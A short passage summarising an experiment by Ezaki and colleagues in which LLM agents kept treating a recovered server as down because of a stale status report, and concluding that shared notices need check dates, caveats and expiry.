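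A finding can also become outdated. In the server experiment, the status report still listed the larger server as down after it had recovered. When Ezaki and colleagues gave agents on two models only the basic rules, or the rules with a reminder, no agent tried the server in 1,152 decisions. Adding 69 words explaining that the server might recover made almost no difference when the report gave one date for both servers. With a longer report that dated each server's status separately, 58% of the agents on one model and 99% of those on the other tried the recovered server. A further test showed that the separate dates caused most of the increase. A notice that the factory has closed should therefore show when somebody last checked, mention that the factory may reopen, and expire unless somebody renews it.
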